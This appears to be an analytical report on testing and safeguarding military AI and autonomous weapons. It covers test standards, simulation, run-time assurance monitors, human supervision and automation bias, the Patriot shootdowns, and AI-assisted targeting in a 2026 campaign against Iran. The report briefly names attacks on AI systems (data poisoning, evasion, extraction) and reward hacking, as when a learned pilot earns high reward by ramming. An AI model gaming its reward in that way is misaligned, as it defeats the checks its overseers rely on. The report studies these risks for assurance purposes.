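The manual also requires testers to attack the system using evasion (deceiving it with misleading inputs), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), interrogation (questioning it to learn how it responds) and extraction (getting information out of it). They must also consider attacks on its sensors. Each programme must state what will trigger new tests after fielding, such as a change in the data the system receives.

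The manual leaves testers to define what counts as enough and doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will be used. Letting testers set the standard is reasonable because no single number would suit both a recogniser and a missile, but it also lets a programme that is running late choose an easy one.

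The manual still excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI in the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to 10 July, shows no amendments to the December 2024 edition. The manual therefore did not cover the learned pilot or the planning agent a month after the Pentagon launched Agent Network, though the general rules for operational testing presumably still applied to them.

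The four datasets would not suit the learned pilot well. It learns by flying rather than from labelled examples, so there are no answers to hide. Testers could instead hide scenarios and simulated opponents from its developers.

### What the 2025 guidebooks changed

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) tells government testers that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It asks them to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because a good average reveals little about the worst case.

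For most physical systems, engineers know where performance will change abruptly. An aircraft's behaviour does so near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets much harder once the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Between such points, performance usually changes smoothly, so testers can try a few conditions and estimate the rest. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes are. They can be scattered throughout the conditions in which the system otherwise works well, and a difference in conditions too small for testers to reproduce may trigger one.

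The February guidebook leaves a full treatment of reinforcement learning and generative AI to later editions, and its guidance on reinforcement learning is partly unconvincing. The Department of Defense calls the reward function the natural measure of performance, arguing that developers would have used any better measure as the reward. But it also wants testers to look for "reward hacking", where software earns a high reward in unintended ways. Testers can't find that by looking at the reward, because a software pilot that has learned to ram may score very well.

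In its September guidebook, the Department of Defense expects testers to keep monitoring a system and trying to break it after troops have received it, because many serious failures are very rare. It also suggests certifying autonomous systems one task at a time, as instructors do with people. The guidebooks' advice is not binding.

They also disagree about failure rates. In February the department wrote that the discovery of software defects does not follow traditional failure-rate models, and that errors in machine learning are similarly unpredictable. In September it recommended plotting failures over time, as engineers do for hardware, to predict when a system will be good enough. It also warned that most models used for this ignore changes in the environment. A falling failure rate is good evidence that developers are fixing the faults that testers find, but much weaker evidence about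 faults that only an enemy would trigger.

### Choosing the trials

An autonomous system may face many billions of combinations of conditions. Testing just one billion of them, at one per second, would take about 32 years, so testers need ways to choose which combinations to test.

Combinatorial designs rest on the idea that many failures come from two or three conditions occurring together. Suppose testers want to vary the weather, the video link and the background, with two settings for each. There are eight combinations, but four trials are enough to include every pair of settings:

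| Trial | Weather | Video link | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clear | Good | Open field |
| 2 | Clear | Weak | Woods |
| 3 | Rain | Good | Woods |
| 4 | Rain | Weak | Open field |

The savings grow quickly as conditions are added. Thirteen conditions with three settings each have 1,594,323 combinations, but 15 trials can cover every pair of settings. If the system passes every trial, no pair of settings causes a failure every time it occurs. Passing the four trials above wouldn't rule out a failure that needs rain, a weak link and woods together, because none of them includes all three. Testers also can't estimate a failure rate from these results, because they chose the trials for coverage rather than at random. Finally, rain is a single setting in the table, but its effect on a camera lens varies from shower to shower, so a learned recogniser that passes in one may fail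 in another.

Boundary search looks for the point where performance breaks down, using each result to choose the next trial. If the recogniser finds tanks at 2 kilometres and misses them at 6, testers try 4, then halve the remaining gap each time. Six trials locate the limit to within about 60 metres. This works well if there is only one limit. If the recogniser also has a blind spot at 1.3 kilometres, the search will miss it. Automated tools can search many conditions at once, but they need a good simulator and are mainly useful for identifying the most informative live trials.

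In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the system fail. This is the best way to test a system against an adaptive enemy, because one reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists, however well the system did in 3,000 ordinary trials. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the system may be robust or the searchers may have lacked skill, time or an accurate idea of what the enemy would do. Testers also cannot turn the results into a failure rate, because they were deliberately looking for failures.

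Mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a failure. A tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, or simple calculating units, but language models are orders of magnitude larger. Engineers also have to state the property precisely, which is possible for "never command a turn tighter than a set limit" but much harder for "never mistake a school bus for a tank".

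### Substitute aircraft and simulated hours

Surrogate platforms let testers try the software on something cheaper or better understood than the real weapon. The Department of Defense describes a progression from simulated physics models to small, cheap drones, then to the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. A surrogate can even be a foam hobby aircraft, so the Air Force loses very little if a sign error in the software makes it crash. But small aircraft may not have room for the full computer, and tests on any substitute can miss faults that arise only when the software runs with the real aircraft's sensors and controls. A thousand fault-free hours on a surrogate are good evidence about the software's logic, but they don't count as a thousand hours on the weapon.

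Simulation allows far more trials. The most faithful simulators run the system's actual software at normal speed, so 1,000 of them running nonstop would take 125 days to simulate three million hours. That is expensive but possible. Testers also need access to the software, and the government may not have bought the rights to it.

How much the simulated hours are worth depends on how well the simulator matches reality. If the real aircraft fails on a sortie, either the simulator would have shown the failure too, or the simulator is wrong about that sortie. So

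$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{simulator wrong})$$

A million simulated sorties without a failure show that the system rarely fails in simulation, but they don't show how often the simulator is wrong. Testers can put a limit on that error rate only by comparing the simulator's predictions with live sorties. Suppose they fly 100 live sorties without a failure, and the simulator predicted every result correctly. By the zero-failure rule, they can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong less than 3% of the time. This implies a real failure rate below about 3%, which the 100 live sorties would have shown without a simulator.

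Testers need other reasons to trust the simulator before they can claim more, and they often have some. Engineers understand an F-16's turns well enough to confirm a model of them with a few flights. But they have no comparable theory of how a recogniser responds to dust, or how an enemy commander responds to surprise. Testers can also fly their live sorties where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, and compare the spread of live and simulated results as well as the averages.

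DOT&E says that validating digital models requires live data. The Department of Defense says in its February guidebook that no available method can validate a simulation in conditions where there are no live data and the system may behave erratically. Testers often want a simulator for those same conditions, such as a mass attack with heavy jamming.

### Did human-operated weapons ever meet this standard?

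Human pilots and gunners have never had to meet standards like these. By the same arithmetic, a pilot who passes 20 check flights has shown only that their failure rate is below 14%, yet air forces send that pilot to war. An air force that requires an AI system to complete 2,995 sorties without a failure may reject a system that would kill fewer bystanders than the crew it would replace.

One good way to set the limit is to use human performance on the same task as a baseline, as the Department of Defense recommends in its September guidebook. If operators wrongly approve one in every 50 bad flags, software doing the same job would need 149 trials without an error to show that it does better. The department concedes that suitable human standards may not exist and that it is still developing tools to set them. Programmes could start by putting people through the same trials as the software.

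The comparison with human pilots is a weaker argument about how much evidence to ask for. Twenty check flights reveal a lot about a person because instructors already know how people behave. Someone who recognises a school bus in rain will almost certainly recognise one in snow, but an image-recognition model may not. Human pilots also make different mistakes from one another, whereas if a fleet of 500 aircraft shares software, a fault in it is present in all of them. Testers of older weapons could rely on the operator to notice unusual conditions and adjust, but for an autonomous weapon they have to test whether the software can do that.

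A reasonable policy would allow a system an error rate no higher than a human's but require more evidence than a person has to provide. Since nobody can collect all that evidence before the first deployment, commanders could begin with tasks where a failure would do little harm, such as having the learned pilot carry sensors over open sea. Each month of such flying could add hours without a failure in real conditions, which would count as evidence as long as nobody changed the software.

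## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the system runs?

Engineers can block some unsafe actions while a system runs, even if nobody understands the software that controls it. They add a simpler program that monitors the system and takes over before it crosses a safety limit, which is called run-time assurance. Engineers first have to work out which limits to enforce. The approach works well when sensors can measure how close the system is to a limit, such as a minimum height above the ground, but badly when the limit depends on a judgment, such as who counts as a civilian.

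### Turning hazards into limits

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. This suits AI, because a learned pilot can cause a crash while every component works as designed. The Department of Defense describes four steps in its September 2025 guidebook. For a robot vehicle, they might go like this:

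1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a constraint. "The vehicle gets too close to a person" becomes "the vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from people".
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would cause a hazard in some situation. Accelerating is fine on an empty road but unsafe behind a soldier.
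4. They work out why the system might give such a command. For example, a sensor reading may arrive late, or the operator and the software may each assume that the other is steering.

Every constraint needs a controller to enforce it, such as a device, a program or a human procedure. If a constraint has none, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) advises designers to add one and repeat the analysis, since the new controller can fail too.

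One team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft's mandatory safety reviews but before its test flights. According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Several issues concerned the safeguards themselves, including inadequate protection against leaving the aircraft's flight limits and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for handing control back to a human. This is good evidence that STPA finds problems that ordinary reviews miss, but its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and it doesn't estimate how likely each problem is.

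### A learned drone in the wind

Analysts can examine a conventional drone's navigation and obstacle avoidance as separate pieces of software. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Army, therefore divided the mission into phases and tested the trained network on each one.

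Their simulated drone had to deliver a package in a forest while staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. For the obstacle-avoidance phase, they identified four unsafe control actions:

| Type of error | What the drone does | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing action | Doesn't avoid an obstacle ahead | Gets too close |
| Unneeded action | Swerves when there is no obstacle | Can't recover from the manoeuvre |
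| Wrong timing | Swerves too late | Gets too close |
| Wrong amount | Doesn't swerve hard enough | Gets too close |

The researchers then made the conditions harder, recording 20 runs in each main scenario. With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded every time. With a cluster of three trees, an obstacle it had not trained on, it succeeded in 90% of runs. Wind was worse:

| Wind speed | Success rate with one tree |
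| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Most failures in wind came from swerving too little or too much. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from the same team dated September 2025, reports that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%. The slides call the 55% condition "heavy wind", but the later paper calls it medium. The paper describes the extra training (3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles) but leaves the results for future work.

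Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the original drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. This is too generous, because one failure in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 22%. In calm air, the drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree, but its success rate was still 100% because it didn't crash. The study is more convincing as a way of finding weaknesses. The wind limit it produces is also easy to enforce, since anyone with a wind gauge can check it.

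### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a way to enforce such limits from moment to moment. The sequence repeats many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a learned pilot, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
3. If the vehicle would still be safe there, a switch lets the command through.
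4. If it wouldn't, the switch hands control to a trusted backup, a simple controller that engineers have already verified.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted state is in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the untrusted controller wants, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one the vehicle carries out. $C_S$ is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.

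This set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. The switch therefore has to happen while the backup can still succeed, which may be well before the situation looks dangerous.

The right backup depends on the vehicle. A ground robot can brake, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and might instead circle in clear airspace. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. Switching back as soon as the danger passes may make the vehicle flip rapidly between the two controllers, while waiting longer takes more time from the mission. A more complex design changes the unsafe command only as much as necessary, which gives smoother movement but needs more computing power.

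The monitor doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so a developer could retrain the learned pilot every month without verifying the monitor again. This would solve part of the retesting problem, but only for the hazards that the monitor covers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. If the backup had to take over every minute, the aircraft might stay safe but would never finish a mission.

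Engineers can protect the monitor through code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from all other software so that a fault elsewhere can't spread to it. The Department of Defense also recommends separate development environments, and lighter testing for changes to noncritical software. With AI, it can be hard to tell which software is noncritical. For example, a new image recogniser is safety-critical if the monitor relies on it to locate obstacles, even though it may look like a minor update.

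### When must a robot vehicle brake?

Suppose a robot vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 22.5 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must start braking before an obstacle is within 22.5 metres, because the brakes take time to respond and the sensor may overstate the distance.

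| Reason for the distance | Metres |
| --- | --- |
| Braking from 15 m/s | 22.5 |
| Delay of 0.2 seconds at 15 m/s | 3 |
| Sensor error of up to 4 metres | 4 |
| Distance at which the monitor must act | 29.5 |

If the designers forgot the delay and the sensor error, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. The calculation also assumes dry ground. On mud that halves the braking force, the monitor would have to act at 52 metres, so it needs some way to detect the type of ground.

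Safety margins slow the vehicle down and can make it stop earlier than necessary. If the sensor understates the distance by 4 metres, the vehicle stops 8 metres short of an obstacle it might have had room to steer around. In woods where it can see only 20 metres ahead, it has to slow to under 12 m/s to keep the same protection.

False alarms can harm the mission much more. A monitor that checks for obstacles ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour, and in a convoy everything behind it has to stop too. Requiring three alarms in a row before the vehicle brakes would eliminate nearly all the false stops if the errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because a cloud of dust lasts for many checks. It would also add 0.2 seconds of delay, so the monitor would have to start reacting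 at 32.5 metres. An enemy who knows what sets off the alarm could also trigger it to stop the convoy in a chosen place.

### Fighter jets that avoid the ground

Run-time assurance has its best record in fighter jets with human pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). In 2014 the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent such crashes. As Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains, the system compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

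In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they can't give a failure rate because the counts leave out failures.

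Much of the design effort went into preventing false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up wouldn't bother pilots if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on.

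Few problems in battle are as simple as avoiding a collision with the ground. Unlike an enemy, the ground doesn't move and can't deceive anyone. Detailed maps of it exist, and one manoeuvre works almost every time.

There is much less public evidence for learned controllers. The AI agents that flew the X-62A had safety pilots on board, so those flights don't show that an automatic backup would have been enough. Much of the American research concerns spacecraft, which suit run-time assurance because their motion follows well-known equations. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) draws on studies of learned controllers that dock satellites under run-time assurance, and *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites a method that uses small drones to imitate spacecraft flying close together. There seems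 to be no public count of saves for learned controllers like the one for Auto GCAS, and a few successful demonstrations wouldn't show how often the monitor fails.

### Limits that a monitor can't measure

A monitor can check the distance to a wall against a set limit, but no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. To check that, the monitor would need its own image recogniser, which would be about as complex and unpredictable as the software it supervises. A second recogniser might still catch some mistakes, but engineers could no longer call the monitor simple or verified. Even for physical limits, the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

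Designers can instead enforce limits that a monitor can measure. A monitor could block any shot that would land within 300 metres of a hospital on a stored list, or limit how many times a weapon fires in an hour. These rules would prevent some terrible mistakes, but they wouldn't protect a family driving along an open road.

A geofence, a boundary on a map that the vehicle or its weapons must not cross, is probably the most useful substitute. It needs a margin, as braking does. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 200 m/s needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn parallel to it in a steady 2 g turn. If its position estimate is off by 1.5 kilometres (0.8 nautical miles) after an hour without satellite navigation, it has to start turning nearly 4 kilometres away. For a weapon, the fence should apply to where the shot lands, because an aircraft inside the fence can hit something outside it.

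Geofences reduce risk without removing it. In the earlier example of a drone whose recogniser wrongly flags 45 trucks and buses, an operator who approves one bad flag in 50 has a 60% chance of ordering at least one wrongful strike. If 40 of those vehicles are in a town where a geofence blocks all firing, the chance falls to

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.10$$

That is a large improvement, but MIL-STD-882E would still rate the risk as high.

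Most monitors also protect the vehicle rather than the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its budget. This could stop an AI pilot from chasing a target too far to get home. Someone must still express the mission as conditions a program can check. Senczyszyn and colleagues also note that such safeguards work poorly when the system behaves in ways their designers didn't anticipate.

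### Stopping, jamming and lost links

In the stopping-distance example, a stationary vehicle counts as safe, but under fire, being stationary may be the worst state. A robot truck that halts in an ambush becomes an easy target and may trap the vehicles behind it. The designers could have it drive to cover instead, but the monitor would then need the enemy's position, which is much harder to measure than the distance to an obstacle.

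Stopping can be hazardous even in peacetime. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used software from Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, becoming a potential danger to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Crews worked until 9 the next morning to tow them in. The Navy said it handled the exercise safely.

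Jamming can make the monitor and the untrusted controller fail together if they share sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. But if smoke and jamming together blind both sensors once in 1,000, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000. Ukrainian troops found that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation, according to Reuters reporting summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A geofence that relied on the same navigation signal would also be unreliable under such jamming. Anduril replied to the coverage that it does fail a lot, and in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* it called isolated setbacks an essential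 part of progress.

An off switch needs a working link, so designers often reverse the logic and have the vehicle act by itself when it stops receiving a regular signal. They have to choose how long it waits. With a ten-second limit, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 150 metres before it reacts, but with a one-second limit it may stop every time it passes behind a hill. They also have to choose what it does next:

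| Behaviour after losing the link | Main advantage | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop or circle | The vehicle stays where people can find it | The enemy can find it too |
| Return to base | Its crew may recover it | It may follow a predictable route or lead the enemy home |
| Continue the mission but hold fire | Jamming doesn't end a reconnaissance flight | It can't defend itself or others |
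| Continue the mission, including attacks | Jamming has the least effect | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack |

The best response to a failed link depends on the mission. Holding fire is a sensible default for a weapon near civilians, while an unarmed drone over open sea can probably continue. Commanders need to choose the response before the mission because they can't change it after the link fails.

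### Accidents with uncrewed craft

Recent accidents suggest that the connections between parts deserve as much attention as the AI. In June 2025 a drone boat made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while being towed. It capsized the support boat and threw that boat's captain, who was rescued, into the water. The Maritime Executive reported that a person had sent the drone boat a command by mistake. An interlock, a device that prevents incompatible actions from happening together, could have kept the engine from responding during towing. STPA should reveal the need for one, since "the engine starts under tow" is an obvious unsafe control action.

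The following month, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that they stemmed from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The companies and the Navy declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source.

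The cause of a more recent crash is better documented. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs, crashed shortly after take-off, hurting nobody but leaving the aircraft a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the Air Force took part in the review that reached this conclusion. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) that the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

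An autopilot keeps an aircraft stable and carries out commands such as "turn left" from a person, a learned pilot or a backup controller. Switching to a backup wouldn't have helped if the backup sent its commands through the same autopilot, which had the wrong figures for the aircraft's weight and balance.

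## Does human supervision make an AI system safe?

Human supervision makes an AI system safer if the supervisor has time to check its output and has relevant information that the system lacks. In battle, supervisors often have too little time, no such information, or both. Yet armed forces rely on them most where other safeguards are weakest. For example, a run-time monitor can prevent an aircraft from flying into the ground, but it can't determine whether the people in a truck are civilians, so a person has to make that judgment.

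A human supervisor is either "in the loop", where they must approve each action before the system takes it, or "on the loop", where they watch the system act and can stop it.

### What people contribute

People know things about a situation that never reach the software. Suppose an image recogniser correctly flags an armoured vehicle parked beside a field hospital. An operator who knows about the hospital can hold fire, and a lawyer can advise whether the expected harm to patients would be excessive. A court martial can try a commander who attacks anyway, but nobody can punish the recogniser.

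An opinion article in Global Security Review defends American targeting on the grounds that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and commanders make the final decision and answer for the outcome. Under the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, commanders remain the final approval authority.

This is a fair account of who is responsible, but a commander can be fully responsible for a strike and still approve a bad target. The information on the screen may be wrong, or the commander may have 40 more targets to approve before noon. Commanders who could face trial have a reason to be careful, but no new way to spot such mistakes.

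### How many mistakes get through

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 50 mistakes lets 10 through. Under time pressure, the same reviewer might catch only 30% and let 35 through. In general, with $N$ recommendations, an error rate of $e$ and a reviewer who catches a share $c$ of the errors, the number that get through is

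$$N e (1-c)$$

Developers can lower $e$, but this may also lower $c$, because people get worse at noticing things that rarely happen. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded from decades of research that people often struggle to oversee AI. They become less vigilant, and they trust the system too much or too little. Designers make this worse when they give supervisors little to do or hide what the system is doing.

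| Wrong recommendations per day | Share the reviewer catches | Mistakes that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |

If a new version of the software makes 10 mistakes a day instead of 50, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of them instead of 80%, the number the reviewer misses falls only from 10 a day to 7.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the 950 correct ones loses about 48 valid targets a day. In a war, commanders will notice those losses quickly and may press reviewers to approve more, but they may not discover a wrongly approved target for weeks.

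### Why people and machines make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes and each reviewer catches 80% of them. If the reviewers catch mistakes independently, the two together would let through only 2. But suppose 40 of the mistakes are visible in the drone video and the other 10 come from an old record that lists a building as a barracks. Reviewers who see the same video and record as the software would all catch the 40 and miss the 10, no matter how many reviewers there were. The first reviewer's catch rate is 80% in both cases, so testers can't tell from that figure alone whether more reviewers would help.

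The simplest reason a person and a machine make the same errors is that they rely on the same data. Some scenes are also hard for both. For example, dust that hides an ambulance's markings from a recogniser also hides them from a person. The machine's answer can also change the person's. An operator who sees a box labelled "armoured vehicle" starts looking for a gun barrel and may find something that resembles one. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

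Machines make some errors that people rarely make, and human supervision works well against these. For example, a recogniser that has learned to associate mud with tanks makes a mistake that almost no soldier would make.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented deaths from misplaced reliance on a military machine predate modern AI. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies approaching objects, largely by how they move. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

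Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the jet, and the crew fired because they believed they were under attack. The crew were in the loop, but they had little to check the computer's classification against. Their battery was missing communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might own, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms.

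In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. That approach suits a mass missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles, even rare misclassifications mattered. If the computer mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

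The task force judged that at least eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded, so the automation that contributed to three airmen's deaths probably also saved soldiers on the ground. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That seems right, but the Tornado case suggests that operators also need information from outside the battery.

### Experiments on automation bias

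In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how an automated aid affected students doing a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had the aid, which was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges noticed about 97% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, most students followed it.

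In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions about whether to kill. People saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers only about half the time.

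People in that experiment had some reason to defer. The images went by quickly, they were unsure what they had seen, and they couldn't have known the advice was random. But a targeting officer looking at a blurred image is in much the same position.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew a lot. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers rely on AI too much. The evidence for that is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't assign people their level of knowledge, and people who learn about AI may differ in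 other ways.

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained operators who practise on the system's known failures might do better, but the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the machine.

### Trials in which AI helped

AI aids can also improve decisions considerably. In 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments. The experiments test software that helps battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets.

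In the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, with a similar error rate. In the third, 97% of the best system's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people working in the traditional way, who took about 19 minutes.

If those figures hold up in war, a battle manager who often replaced the software's plan with their own would make the results worse. Advocates of close supervision seldom address this possibility. When software is better than its supervisor at a task, the supervisor can improve the results only by knowing which of its answers to reject.

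There are reasons for caution about the 97%. It is the result for the best of several systems, so luck may have helped put that one on top. The Air Force ran the trials and judged the plans itself, and no real enemy was trying to corrupt the data. A general who worked on the programme said in September 2025 that some machine-made plans weren't workable.

The published figures measure the quality of the plans rather than how often people caught the bad ones. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 3% of 6,000 were unworkable, nobody could read them all to find the 180 bad ones. Battle managers would presumably look only at the highest-ranked options, so testers would need to check the ranking as carefully as the plans.

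### AI-supported targeting in the Iran campaign

The United States used AI in targeting on a large scale during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it was also used to match American units to targets and to suggest routes and weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

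Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March, however, that Claude didn't directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if officers accepted most of those points.

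A pace of a thousand targets in a day doesn't prove that supervision was poor, because the time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers. A single officer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, enough for little more than a glance, but twenty officers sharing the work would have nearly half an hour. To judge the supervision, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed each target, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected.

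### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the attack, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. By 23 October, the Pentagon still hadn't published its investigation.

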